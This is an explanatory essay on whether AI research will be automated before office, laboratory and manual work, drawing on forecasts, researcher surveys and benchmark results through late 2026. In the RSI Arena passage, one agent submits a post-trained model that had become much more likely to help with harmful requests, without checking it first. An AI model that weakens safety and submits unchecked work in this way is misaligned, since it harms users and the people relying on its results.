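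Their other evidence against a dramatic acceleration was that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without causing one. Critics answered that the tools had only recently become good and that few organizations had adapted to them. That reply is stronger now that AI companies have agents do far more of their programming. The critics also pointed out that governments may care less about total growth than about leading in AI, chips and weapons, and could push for automated research in those fields even if automating office work would add more to the economy.

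### Why AI researchers put their own job last

AI researchers once expected their own work to be among the last to be automated. In early surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers first, then retail salespeople, then surgeons, and AI researchers last. AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the results of the first survey.

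*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the wording for 2023. An occupation counts as fully automatable when machines can do it without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore any advantage that comes from being human, such as being allowed to sit on a jury. They were also instructed to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the 774 respondents were estimating when machines could do each job, not when employers would replace people. They gave dates for the four occupations first, and then for when every occupation would be automatable.

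None of the other three jobs is mainly computer-based, so the ranking cannot show whether AI research is closer to automation than accounting or law. It does conflict with the strong version of the opposing view, that a job done entirely on computers will be automated before surgery.

AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives no ranking of occupations, so it doesn't show whether AI researchers still come last. The answers it reports depend heavily on the wording of the question. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the researchers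 who ran the survey do not know why they differ so much. The question about AI researchers uses the occupation wording, which probably makes the date later. But the questions about truck drivers and surgeons use the same wording, so it is less likely to explain why AI researchers come last.

One possible explanation is that respondents know their own job best. An AI researcher remembers experiments that failed for no obvious reason, but may never have calmed an angry customer or handled unexpected bleeding during surgery. Another possible explanation is vanity. Asking surgeons the same question would not easily separate the two, since either could lead surgeons to put surgery last.

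The definition doesn't settle what the job includes, so respondents may also have had different ideas of it. Someone who thinks of AI research as automating whatever people still do would expect it to be automated last, because there would be AI research to do until every other job was automatable. Respondents who think of it as training and testing models could give a much earlier date.

The respondents may also not have been the people who knew most about the newest systems. For the latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of 10%. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and journals the survey sampled from. The ranking is useful evidence that many specialists did not consider their work especially easy to automate, but it is much weaker evidence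 about agents that most respondents had never used.

### What should happen first if the view is right

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to gradually become able to do more tasks over several years or even decades, mainly because companies build more computing power. They expect many office workers to lose their jobs or see them change drastically well before AI transforms science, and they expect the public to notice. They think public opinion about AI would then shift sharply, so politicians would be dealing with automated research in a society that had already been through several waves of job losses.

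*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports that 17 of 25 participants thought companies or governments would increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If so, the public could see only older systems while the newest ones were already doing research.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving across a wide range of work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from many occupations, and found that progress was mostly gradual and broad, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few kinds of work. Erdil and Barnett would predict this result, but it doesn't rule out faster progress in AI research. The study also covered only tasks that language models could attempt, and doing a task adequately is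 much easier than doing a whole job.

The view is about whether AI can do most other computer-based jobs before AI research or at about the same time. It is also easy to confuse with a forecast about when all remote work will be automated. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil said that by full automation he meant "literally everything" that people can do remotely. That includes AI research, so by definition AI research cannot be automated later than all remote work.

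The view also doesn't depend on a particular date. On an Epoch AI podcast about how Barnett and Erdil disagree over timing, Barnett described Erdil's forecasts as the most conservative at the organization, which both have since left. Faster progress in 2026 counts against Erdil's long timeline, but it would count against the order he and Barnett proposed only if the automation of AI research had moved ahead of the automation of other work.

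Suppose an AI company runs its research without human researchers in 2028, while most offices still employ about as many people as before. Erdil and Barnett would have been wrong to expect visible disruption first. But the view that AI research is no nearer to automation than other computer-based work would still hold if the same AI system could do the work of most accountants and paralegals when an employer seriously tried to use it. In that case, the offices would just have been slow to adopt it. The view would be wrong if the system failed at those jobs even with good tools and access to the employer's records.

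## The view that one or more breakthroughs must come first

Erdil and Barnett expect most of the progress to come from more computing power. Others who expect AI research to be automated think current systems lack something that more computing power won't supply and that nobody has invented yet. They include Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and two co-founders of OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy. Dwarkesh Patel, who has hosted much of this debate on his podcast, held this view until 2026. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus go further and consider language models the wrong foundation.

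Most of their forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. That is a broader target than automating AI research. If the missing ability matters less in research than elsewhere, AI research could be automated in three years even if AGI is ten years away.

### What the cautious optimists think is missing

Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. In a June 2025 blog post, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training has ended, without losing earlier skills. Patel had spent about a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying up transcripts. A human editor might do these tasks badly in the first week and well after six months of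 corrections, but the model didn't retain corrections from one session to the next. He would have taken an even bet that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

AI researchers learn this way too. After a year at a company, a researcher knows which test sets contain mistakes and whose results tend not to hold up, and much of this is never written down.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, also took AI companies' purchases as evidence that a human-like learner was not close. The companies were buying practice environments from suppliers to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He argued that this approach would be doomed if a human-like learner were close, since the learner could pick up Excel at work. But a company that expected a better learner in three years might still buy the environments,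 because they improve the products it can sell now.

Sutskever agreed with Patel about continual learning, but his main concern was generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those in training. On Patel's podcast in November 2025, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. He thought today's models were like an even more extreme version of the first student. He estimated that a system able to learn as well as people do was 5 to 20 years away. He thought it would require a new principle of learning, but he declined to describe his own ideas for one, so outsiders can't judge how large an advance he has in mind. His company, Safe Superintelligence, depends on investors believing that such research is worth funding.

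Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's work on self-driving software, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed several weaknesses, including poor memory, no continual learning and clumsy use of computers. He thought they could all be fixed, but not quickly. Much of his caution came from self-driving cars, where an impressive demonstration was followed by years of work on reliability. In his experience, going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. The extra nines matter in long projects. If an experiment has 100 steps and each must succeed, the chance of finishing is

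0.99^100 = 37%, but 0.999^100 = 90%

The calculation assumes that one mistake ruins the experiment. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can do much better.

Karpathy had also used agents to build AI himself. While he was writing a small chatbot from scratch, they kept misunderstanding his code because it was unconventional. He concluded that models were weak at writing code unlike any that already existed, so he doubted that they would soon automate AI research. But he was judging the agents of autumn 2025, and programming is one of the areas where agents have improved most since then.

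Hassabis thinks AGI may need one or two more major advances, perhaps on the scale of the transformer, though he hasn't ruled out that larger versions of current systems will be enough. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He expected faster progress in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, than in natural science. He also said that coming up with a good question is harder than answering one, and he was unsure whether AI could improve itself without human involvement.

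Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubts that such a breakthrough is needed. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that human-style learning probably doesn't matter, because models start with far more knowledge than a new employee and can learn during a task from the text they are given. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%.

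Some people within the industry also doubt current methods. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research department, guaranteed that "the way we train models today will not last", according to Wallstreetcn's *AI needs to be able to self-improve!* (2025). This may not imply that a breakthrough is needed, since companies change their training methods all the time. A series of modest changes might supply the missing ability without any identifiable breakthrough.

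### LeCun, Marcus and a different foundation

LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and Meta's former chief AI scientist, wants to build AI around world models, which predict how a system's surroundings will respond to its actions. The system turns what it observes into a compact description of the current state. It then predicts the state that each of several possible sequences of actions would lead to, and chooses the sequence that ends closest to its goal. LeCun wants the predictions to leave out unpredictable detail. To avoid knocking a glass off a table, for example, a robot must predict that the glass would break, but not where each splinter would land. In January 2025 he expected a new type of architecture to displace language models within three to five years.

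Later results have overtaken some of his arguments against language models. In early 2022 he said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write such things down. Language models could answer questions like this within about a year. He also argued that a model producing one token after another was bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a small chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

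P = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of an error at each step (e) is one in a thousand and there are 10,000 steps (n), the formula puts the chance of a correct result (P) at about 1 in 22,000. Like the calculation about the 100-step experiment, it assumes that a single error makes the result wrong. But newer models work through a problem at length before answering, and they often find an error and go back to correct it.

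LeCun could still be right that robots need world models. But AI research doesn't require handling objects like glasses, so it could be automated without world models.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks AI still lacks explicit symbolic reasoning. A symbolic program represents facts and rules directly. Its rule for multiplication works for numbers of any length because it refers to x and y rather than to particular examples. A neural network instead adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its outputs match its training examples, and it may fail on a case unlike any of them. Marcus has long proposed combining the two, so that networks handle perception and language while symbolic systems store facts and reason about them.

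Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and progress since then has counted against the title's claim. The same year, he offered to bet Elon Musk that AGI would not arrive by 2029. One of his tests was whether AI could take any proof in the mathematical literature and turn it into a form that a computer can check. The proof about quantum computers that Lean accepted in 2026 was a single new proof, so it does not meet this test, but it makes Marcus's prediction that AI will fail the test look much less likely to hold than it did in 2022.

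Marcus argued in 2025 that the most successful systems use symbolic tools, such as programming languages, and that their success supports his proposal. An agent that writes a program to multiply two numbers does benefit from an explicit rule. However, companies got this benefit by giving language models tools rather than by replacing them with a different kind of system. If a language model with tools counts as a hybrid system, the breakthrough Marcus called for is no longer an obstacle.

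The dates in the table refer to different events, so they don't form a ranking from optimist to pessimist. A dash means there is no revised estimate.

| Person | Missing element | Stated date | Latest revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | One or two major advances | 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade (January 2026) | – |
| Sutskever | Generalisation | 5 to 20 years until AI learns as well as people do (November 2025) | – |
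| Karpathy | Memory, continual learning, reliability | About ten years to AGI (October 2025) | – |
| Patel | Learning on the job | Even odds by 2032 (June 2025) | Superintelligence by 2030 (November 2026) |
| LeCun | World models | New architectures displace language models in three to five years (January 2025) | – |
| Marcus | Explicit symbolic reasoning | No AGI by 2029 (May 2022) | – |

### How other AI researchers divide

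These six are famous partly for their strong opinions. To find out what other researchers thought, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other businesses and non-profits. The interviewers asked, among other things, whether there was already a fairly clear path to automating AI research or whether large obstacles remained.

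Most of the researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path of many small improvements. The academics were more divided, and more of them thought conceptual breakthroughs had to come first. Former company researchers were divided too.

Affiliation alone did not determine people's views. One professor described AI research as largely an enormous search through the choices that affect a model's performance. He expected AI to do this search given enough computing power, and said of the work of a PhD student, "I don't see any obstacle to automating them". A PhD student thought current language models couldn't come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do so, which makes it hard to train models to produce them. Yet he also expected AI systems to find significantly more efficient ways of training models within one or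 two years. The two seem to have disagreed less about what AI would soon be able to do than about whether it counts as research.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since a model can easily produce hundreds of ideas. If so, models lack research judgement rather than creativity.

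The company researchers may have been more confident because they had seen unreleased systems and remembered earlier objections that had turned out to be wrong. But companies also attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they have an incentive to impress investors. Academics have the opposite incentive, since some participants said that talk of self-improving AI could damage a university career. The study can't separate these explanations. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, ten of them found through personal contacts and recommendations. Field and colleagues used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The interviews took place a year before the results that changed Patel's mind.

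### Who changed their minds in autumn 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence, by which he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he writes, he would probably have said it was "at least the better part of a decade" away. He thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away".

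Patel published the essay on 13 November, three days before releasing his interview with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two may well have spoken before the essay came out, since Christiano refers in the interview to findings published in early November as a few days old. But that conversation can't have started Patel's change of mind, which he dates in the essay to the previous three months. He had already told the economist Tyler Cowen that we are "a couple years away from systems that match humans across all cognitive domains", as Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) reported on 15 October.

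His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2025 one reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had found a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Patel had once asked Amodei why models that knew so much did not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries, and he thinks they now do this in mathematics.

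The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is "very little evidence" that AI systems "can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but thinks it matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept may be worth more to them than a hundred proofs. AI companies mainly want models that train more efficiently and perform better, even if nobody knows why. His example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many of the necessary ideas were already in use. A system that persistently tried combinations of known ideas might have found it.

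Like Clark's comparison with Lego, the example is more convincing in hindsight, since researchers in 2015 could have combined many other ideas. Christiano makes a similar comparison with mathematics but is more careful about the difference. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he called machine learning "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power, though it attracts more investment.

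Patel's other reason is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI progress. This evidence includes METR's estimate for Anthropic and the growing use of agents by OpenAI's researchers, though the growth in use does not show how much faster their research went.

Christiano's own forecast is more dramatic, with "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if companies do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes him on the two developments that had recently changed his view: AI's performance on research problems in mathematics and computer science, and the findings from METR and Anthropic.

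METR's findings were also the main reason Lifland moved his forecast from about 2030 to 2027. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had already been shortening his timelines, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that the Christiano interview had led him to shorten them further. These changes of mind are therefore not independent, and several of the forecasts would lose support at once if METR's estimate turned out to be much too high.

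Some forecasters changed their views less. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, about five years earlier than his 2025 estimate that automating remote work would take 20 years, although the two estimates may not refer to quite the same thing. thezvi gave a little under a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He also thought that many people were only now reacting to evidence they should have taken seriously months earlier, since METR had largely confirmed what the companies were already claiming.

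None of this evidence shows that AI can now learn on the job, the ability Patel thought was missing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor" and that present models are still worse than people at almost everything. He used to think AI had to be able to learn on the job before it could do most skilled work. He now expects AI to automate AI research without that ability and then to find out how to learn on the job.

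### Whether AI could find the missing methods

Cautious optimists had reasons to expect the missing advances within years, even before AI could help find them. Earlier obstacles were often overcome quickly, as in mathematics and in LeCun's example of the moving table. But many of the problems solved fastest had answers a computer could check, and continual learning is still among the missing advances. Another reason for optimism is that many more people are now working on continual learning. At a large AI conference in December 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI presented a model that rewrites new information as questions and answers and then trains itself on them, according to Wallstreetcn.

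How soon AI research is automated depends heavily on how many advances are missing. Suppose that advances of the right kind arrive at random, once every three years on average. The chance of at least one within four years is

1 − e^(−4/3) = 74%

The chance of at least two is 38%, and of at least three 15%. If AI doubled the rate at which such advances arrive, the chances of at least one, two and three would rise to 93%, 75% and 50%. The three-year average is invented for the example, but the calculation shows why Hassabis's "one or two" is consistent with a wide range of dates, and why it matters so much whether AI can speed them up.

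Counting on that help can be circular. If AI systems can't do AI research because they lack some ability, they can't be relied on to discover that ability by doing AI research. This isn't a problem if people remain in charge and AI only makes them faster. A researcher with an idea for a new learning method could have agents write the code and run fifty versions of it overnight, even if no agent could have thought of the idea. That justifies some optimism, but not Patel's forecast that AI will match the best human researchers before it gains the missing ability.

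Patel's forecast assumes that AI systems that can't learn on the job could find a method that lets AI do so. That isn't contradictory, since people can't fly but have built machines that can. He argues that AI research provides scores that a system can try to improve, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. People master such games much faster than current AI does. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it also proved good at generating images.

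Cindy Wu, whose criticism Patel answers in the same discussion, thinks this skips the hard part, because much of the work of building AGI is turning a vague goal into a score that a system can improve without cheating. Patel's examples only partly address her criticism. Models have been getting better at predicting text for years, but by his own account they still can't learn a job as a person does. The video-game score comes much closer to measuring that ability, but a system might learn to master games quickly by practising on thousands of similar ones and be no better at learning to edit videos.

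Patel also infers that AI researchers can improve training data without being experts in anything else. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did. Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. The result supports Patel's inference for pre-training, but it doesn't cover the later stages, in which companies train models on practice environments for particular jobs.

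Whether the argument is circular also depends on which account of the missing ability is right. Reliability is the easiest ability for agents to help develop, because they can look for errors and test repairs long before they are reliable enough to work alone. Continual learning is harder, but an agent might keep good enough notes to get through the project that solves it. Patel's position is hardest to defend on Sutskever's account. If models do badly whenever a problem is unlike their training, they should do badly at inventing a new principle of learning, and people would have to make that advance themselves.

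## How AI performs at AI research compared with office, laboratory and manual work

Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers before it can edit his videos. If he is right, today's agents should already do better at AI research than at most other jobs. The best way to check would be to give the same agents several kinds of work and measure the results in the same unit.

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) applies METR's time horizons to existing tests from several fields. In programming, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling every 20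 months.

A 40-fold gap is smaller than it sounds if both horizons grow exponentially. If both double every four months, screen-based work is behind by

log₂(40) × 4 = 21 months, or log₂(100) × 4 = 27 months

At those rates, agents would be as good at screen-based work some time in 2027 as they were at programming in mid-2025. But METR suspected that poor tools explained part of the gap, and much office work doesn't require clicking, since an agent can change a spreadsheet by writing code. The comparison also predates the agents of 2026, the best of which are too capable for METR's programming tasks to measure well. More recent evidence comes from separate tests, each scored differently.

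### Training another model

One of Anthropic's models, as Clark reported, made a small training program 52 times faster. In a related test behind OpenAI's High rating, GPT-6.2 Astra cut the time needed to train a small language model by an average of 42.87% and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist, in *2027*, a blog post on self-improving AI. Astra's cut makes training about

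1 / (1 − 0.4287) = 1.75 times faster

A program can only become 52 times faster if the original wastes nearly all of its running time, and a well-tuned original leaves much less to gain, so the difference between these results doesn't mean that OpenAI's model is thirty times worse than Anthropic's. Comparing models on the same task is more informative. thezvi called the new result a huge jump and took it as a sign of how quickly AI becomes very helpful at a task once it is good enough. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three models of that generation below High for self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High four months later.

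In both tasks the agent has one number to improve. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead gave agents the whole project of turning a base model into a useful assistant. A base model has learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, and this one, from the chip maker NVIDIA, had not even learned when to end an answer. Companies fix this with post-training, which trains the model on example conversations and on judgements about which answers are better.

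Ten agents, each running on a different company's model, started from the same base model in late September 2026. Each had up to six days, 1,000 hours of AI chip time and $300 for running its company's model. The agents chose the training data, wrote the code, ran the training and decided which version to submit. Huang and colleagues told the agents that tests and human judges would evaluate the results, but not which tests.

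For comparison, the researchers used the assistant that NVIDIA itself had made from the same base model. They scored each agent's model on a test by how much of the distance to NVIDIA's assistant it had covered:

progress = 100 × (agent's model − base model) / (NVIDIA's assistant − base model)

All ten agents produced a working assistant. The best, trained by GPT-6 Astra, covered a median of 76% of the distance across 12 tests. In blind votes, NVIDIA's assistant scored 21 points higher than Astra's, which means it would win about 53% of votes between the two. Voters tended to prefer longer answers, so the researchers adjusted for length and formatting, after which the two assistants were level. The ratings come from only 795 votes across eleven models, so a small real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

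This is stronger evidence than speeding up a training program, since the agents had to plan, recover from failures and decide when their model was good enough. But no human team worked with the same budget and deadline, so we can't compare agents with researchers hour for hour. NVIDIA's assistant would also probably have scored higher on the tests if it had run with its option to reason before answering. The agents used familiar methods. All of them trained their models on public examples of instructions and answers, and six then trained their models to prefer better answers.

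The agents lost much of their time to memory errors, storage limits and queues. The agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 of its 1,000 processor-hours, yet voters preferred its model to those of two agents that had used nearly all their processor-hours. In a second stage, the agents received the votes on their models and had three more days to improve the models. Eight of the ten narrowed the gap to NVIDIA's assistant in the adjusted ratings, though test scores hardly moved. In a separate round of 65 direct comparisons, NVIDIA's assistant beat Astra's 39 times and lost 18 times.

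One agent made its model worse on the tests, mostly because many answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read. The model also became much more likely to help with harmful requests. The instructions hadn't mentioned safety, but a good researcher would probably have checked for both problems before submitting the model.

Agents can improve quickly at this work when somebody trains them for it. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), an openly available model learned from records of agents doing post-training. Its score on PostTrainBench-Lite, a shortened test of the same kind of work, rose from 5.80 to 53.29. A smaller model trained the same way rose from 0.56 to 15.71. On the full test, the larger model improved the model it was working on in 26 of 28 settings, but only 61 of its 175 attempts brought an improvement. It succeeded largely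 by trying repeatedly, which is practical when a computer can score each attempt.

This supports the weak version of the view that AI research will be automated first, because people who build agents can easily collect records of agents doing AI research. Similar training on good records of accounting work might raise accounting scores just as fast, so the result doesn't show that post-training is naturally easier to learn than accounting.

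Agents have had more trouble improving several abilities at once. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), they chose training data for small models over five rounds, seeing new results after each. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol raised one model's score by 6.9 points on new medical questions and 3.7 in programming, but lowered it by 2.8 in mathematics and 2.7 in science. With another small model, the same agent's results ranged from a loss of 1.2 points in programming to a gain of 2.8 in medicine. Each round allowed only a small amount of training, so a human might not have done much better. But a company that wants a better general model has to manage these trade-offs.

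### Office work

Scores for office work depend heavily on what counts as success. OpenAI's GDPval test, from autumn 2025, uses tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a sales presentation. Experienced professionals compare the model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. The best model in the first results scored 47.6%, and by March 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83.0%.

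The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including video, animation and architectural drawings. An agent succeeds only if the evaluators think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the figure is a poor guide to their present ability. But the two tests came out within weeks of each other, and depending on which one they read, a reader could have concluded that AI was nearly as good as professionals or that it was almost useless to a client.

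Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of task. In GDPval, the model gets a clear brief and has to produce a file, while the freelance projects took people almost 29 hours on average, and one broken part could ruin a whole project. Patel's trouble with video editing is consistent with the freelance results.

In newer tests, agents do more of the work around a document. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in September 2026 and took about 40 minutes per task, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, where the agent must automate a multi-step workflow rather than explain how to do it, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic multi-step professional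 tasks.

GPT-6.2 Astra gained another 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam in November, at less than a third of the cost, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That would put it at 64.5% if the September score is the baseline. OpenAI also claimed a 5.5-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) notes that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a substitute model took over. On GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer consulting, finance and design projects, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra.

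OpenAI says it trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. On Harvey LAB-AA, one of the legal tests OpenAI cites, a model must produce an accurate document that meets every requirement of a detailed brief. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. So AI companies are also trying to improve their models at office work, which weakens the argument that AI research will be automated first simply because companies focus on it.

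The Indian Express gives scores for both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on several tests, which allows a rough comparison of how much AI improved at office work and at programming from one model to the other. A gain from 18% to 41% is hard to compare with one from 66% to 73%, so it is a little fairer to compare the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing). If the time-horizon formula from the first section held for each test, and success fell equally steeply with task length, a larger rise in the odds would also mean a larger rise in the time horizon.

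| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in the odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (workflows) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 3.2 times |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software and system configuration) | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 times |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 65.7% | 72.6% | 1.4 times |

Scores improved most on the office workflows, less on the programming tasks, and least on operating a computer. This is some evidence against the view that programming will pull steadily ahead of office work. But the comparison covers only two models, OpenAI chose which results to publish, and a specific new feature can raise a model's score on a particular test. The figures are much better evidence that office abilities are still improving quickly than that they are improving faster than research abilities.

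### Laboratories, homes and roads

Agents can already plan some laboratory research when other machines carry it out. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way to make proteins outside living cells. The model proposed mixtures, the laboratory tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next ones. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of making the test protein was 40% below the previous best. People still prepared materials and loaded the machines.

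This is a search with a numerical score, much like speeding up a training program, so AI research isn't the only science that has such scores. It worked because the laboratory could test thousands of small mixtures at a time. A company testing whether a drug helps patients can't run thousands of tests at once.

Even with automated equipment, somebody has to work out what an experiment produced. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley announced that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that it had made no new materials, because the software had misread X-ray measurements and some of the compounds were already known. The robots had mixed and heated the powders as intended. The dispute was about the analysis, which agents could in principle do on a computer.

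OpenAI's GPT-6.2 tests also separate laboratory work into parts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test that asks the model to predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model can't have read the answers. In another test, the company Sequitur Research asks the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and plan how to check the result, all in simulation. Even a perfect score on this second test wouldn't show whether the model could cope with a blocked pipette or a contaminated sample.

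Robots face this kind of trouble constantly. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated a robot that could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. It was trained on data from about a hundred other homes, along with other robots' movements and material from the web. This was progress, because earlier robots had mostly needed training in the room where they would work, but the robot still made mistakes that a person would not. The job of a cleaner is also more demanding than the demonstration, since it requires finishing a whole house, several times a day, without breaking anything valuable.

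Self-driving cars show how long it can take to go from a demonstration to a service. Google started its project in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger through Austin, Texas, with nobody else on board. The project, by then a company called Waymo, opened paid driverless rides to the public five years later, in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area. A car must also handle rare events safely the first time, while failures in AI research do less harm. That is a strong reason to expect AI research to be automated before driving or housework is automated everywhere. It is not a reason to expect AI research to be automated before accounting, where mistakes are also often reversible.

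### Comparing unlike scores

Laid side by side, the results show how little the tests have in common:

| Work | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Speed up a small training program | A person, about 4 times faster in four to eight hours | 52 times faster (April 2026) |
| AI research | Turn a base model into an assistant | NVIDIA's own assistant | 76% of the gap covered (October 2026) |
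| Office | GDPval documents | A professional's work | Won or tied 83.0% (March 2026) |
| Office | Freelance projects | The freelancer's work | 2.5% acceptable (October 2025) |
| Laboratory | Find a cheaper protein mixture | The previous best mixture | 40% cheaper (February 2026) |
| Manual | Tidy an unfamiliar home | What a person would do | Partial success, with mistakes (April 2025) |

A 52-fold speed-up and an 83% win rate cannot be compared directly because they have no common unit. The baselines also differ. A few hours of one person's work is a much weaker baseline than a company's finished product, and the strength of a freelancer's accepted project varies with the freelancer.

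The tests also favour tasks that are easy to check, which probably overstates AI's ability at AI research more than at office work. It is easy to check whether an agent has made a program faster, but no score in the table measures whether the agent would have chosen a question worth a month's computing power. Open-ended trials, in which agents choose more of the research themselves, are a better guide to that ability. Office tests also leave out skills such as persuading a client to change an unworkable brief. But if agents could do everything except deal with clients, an accounting firm could keep a few people for that and need far fewer accountants. Agents that couldn't choose good questions would be a bigger problem for an AI company, because the choice of question determines whether the rest of the research is worth doing.

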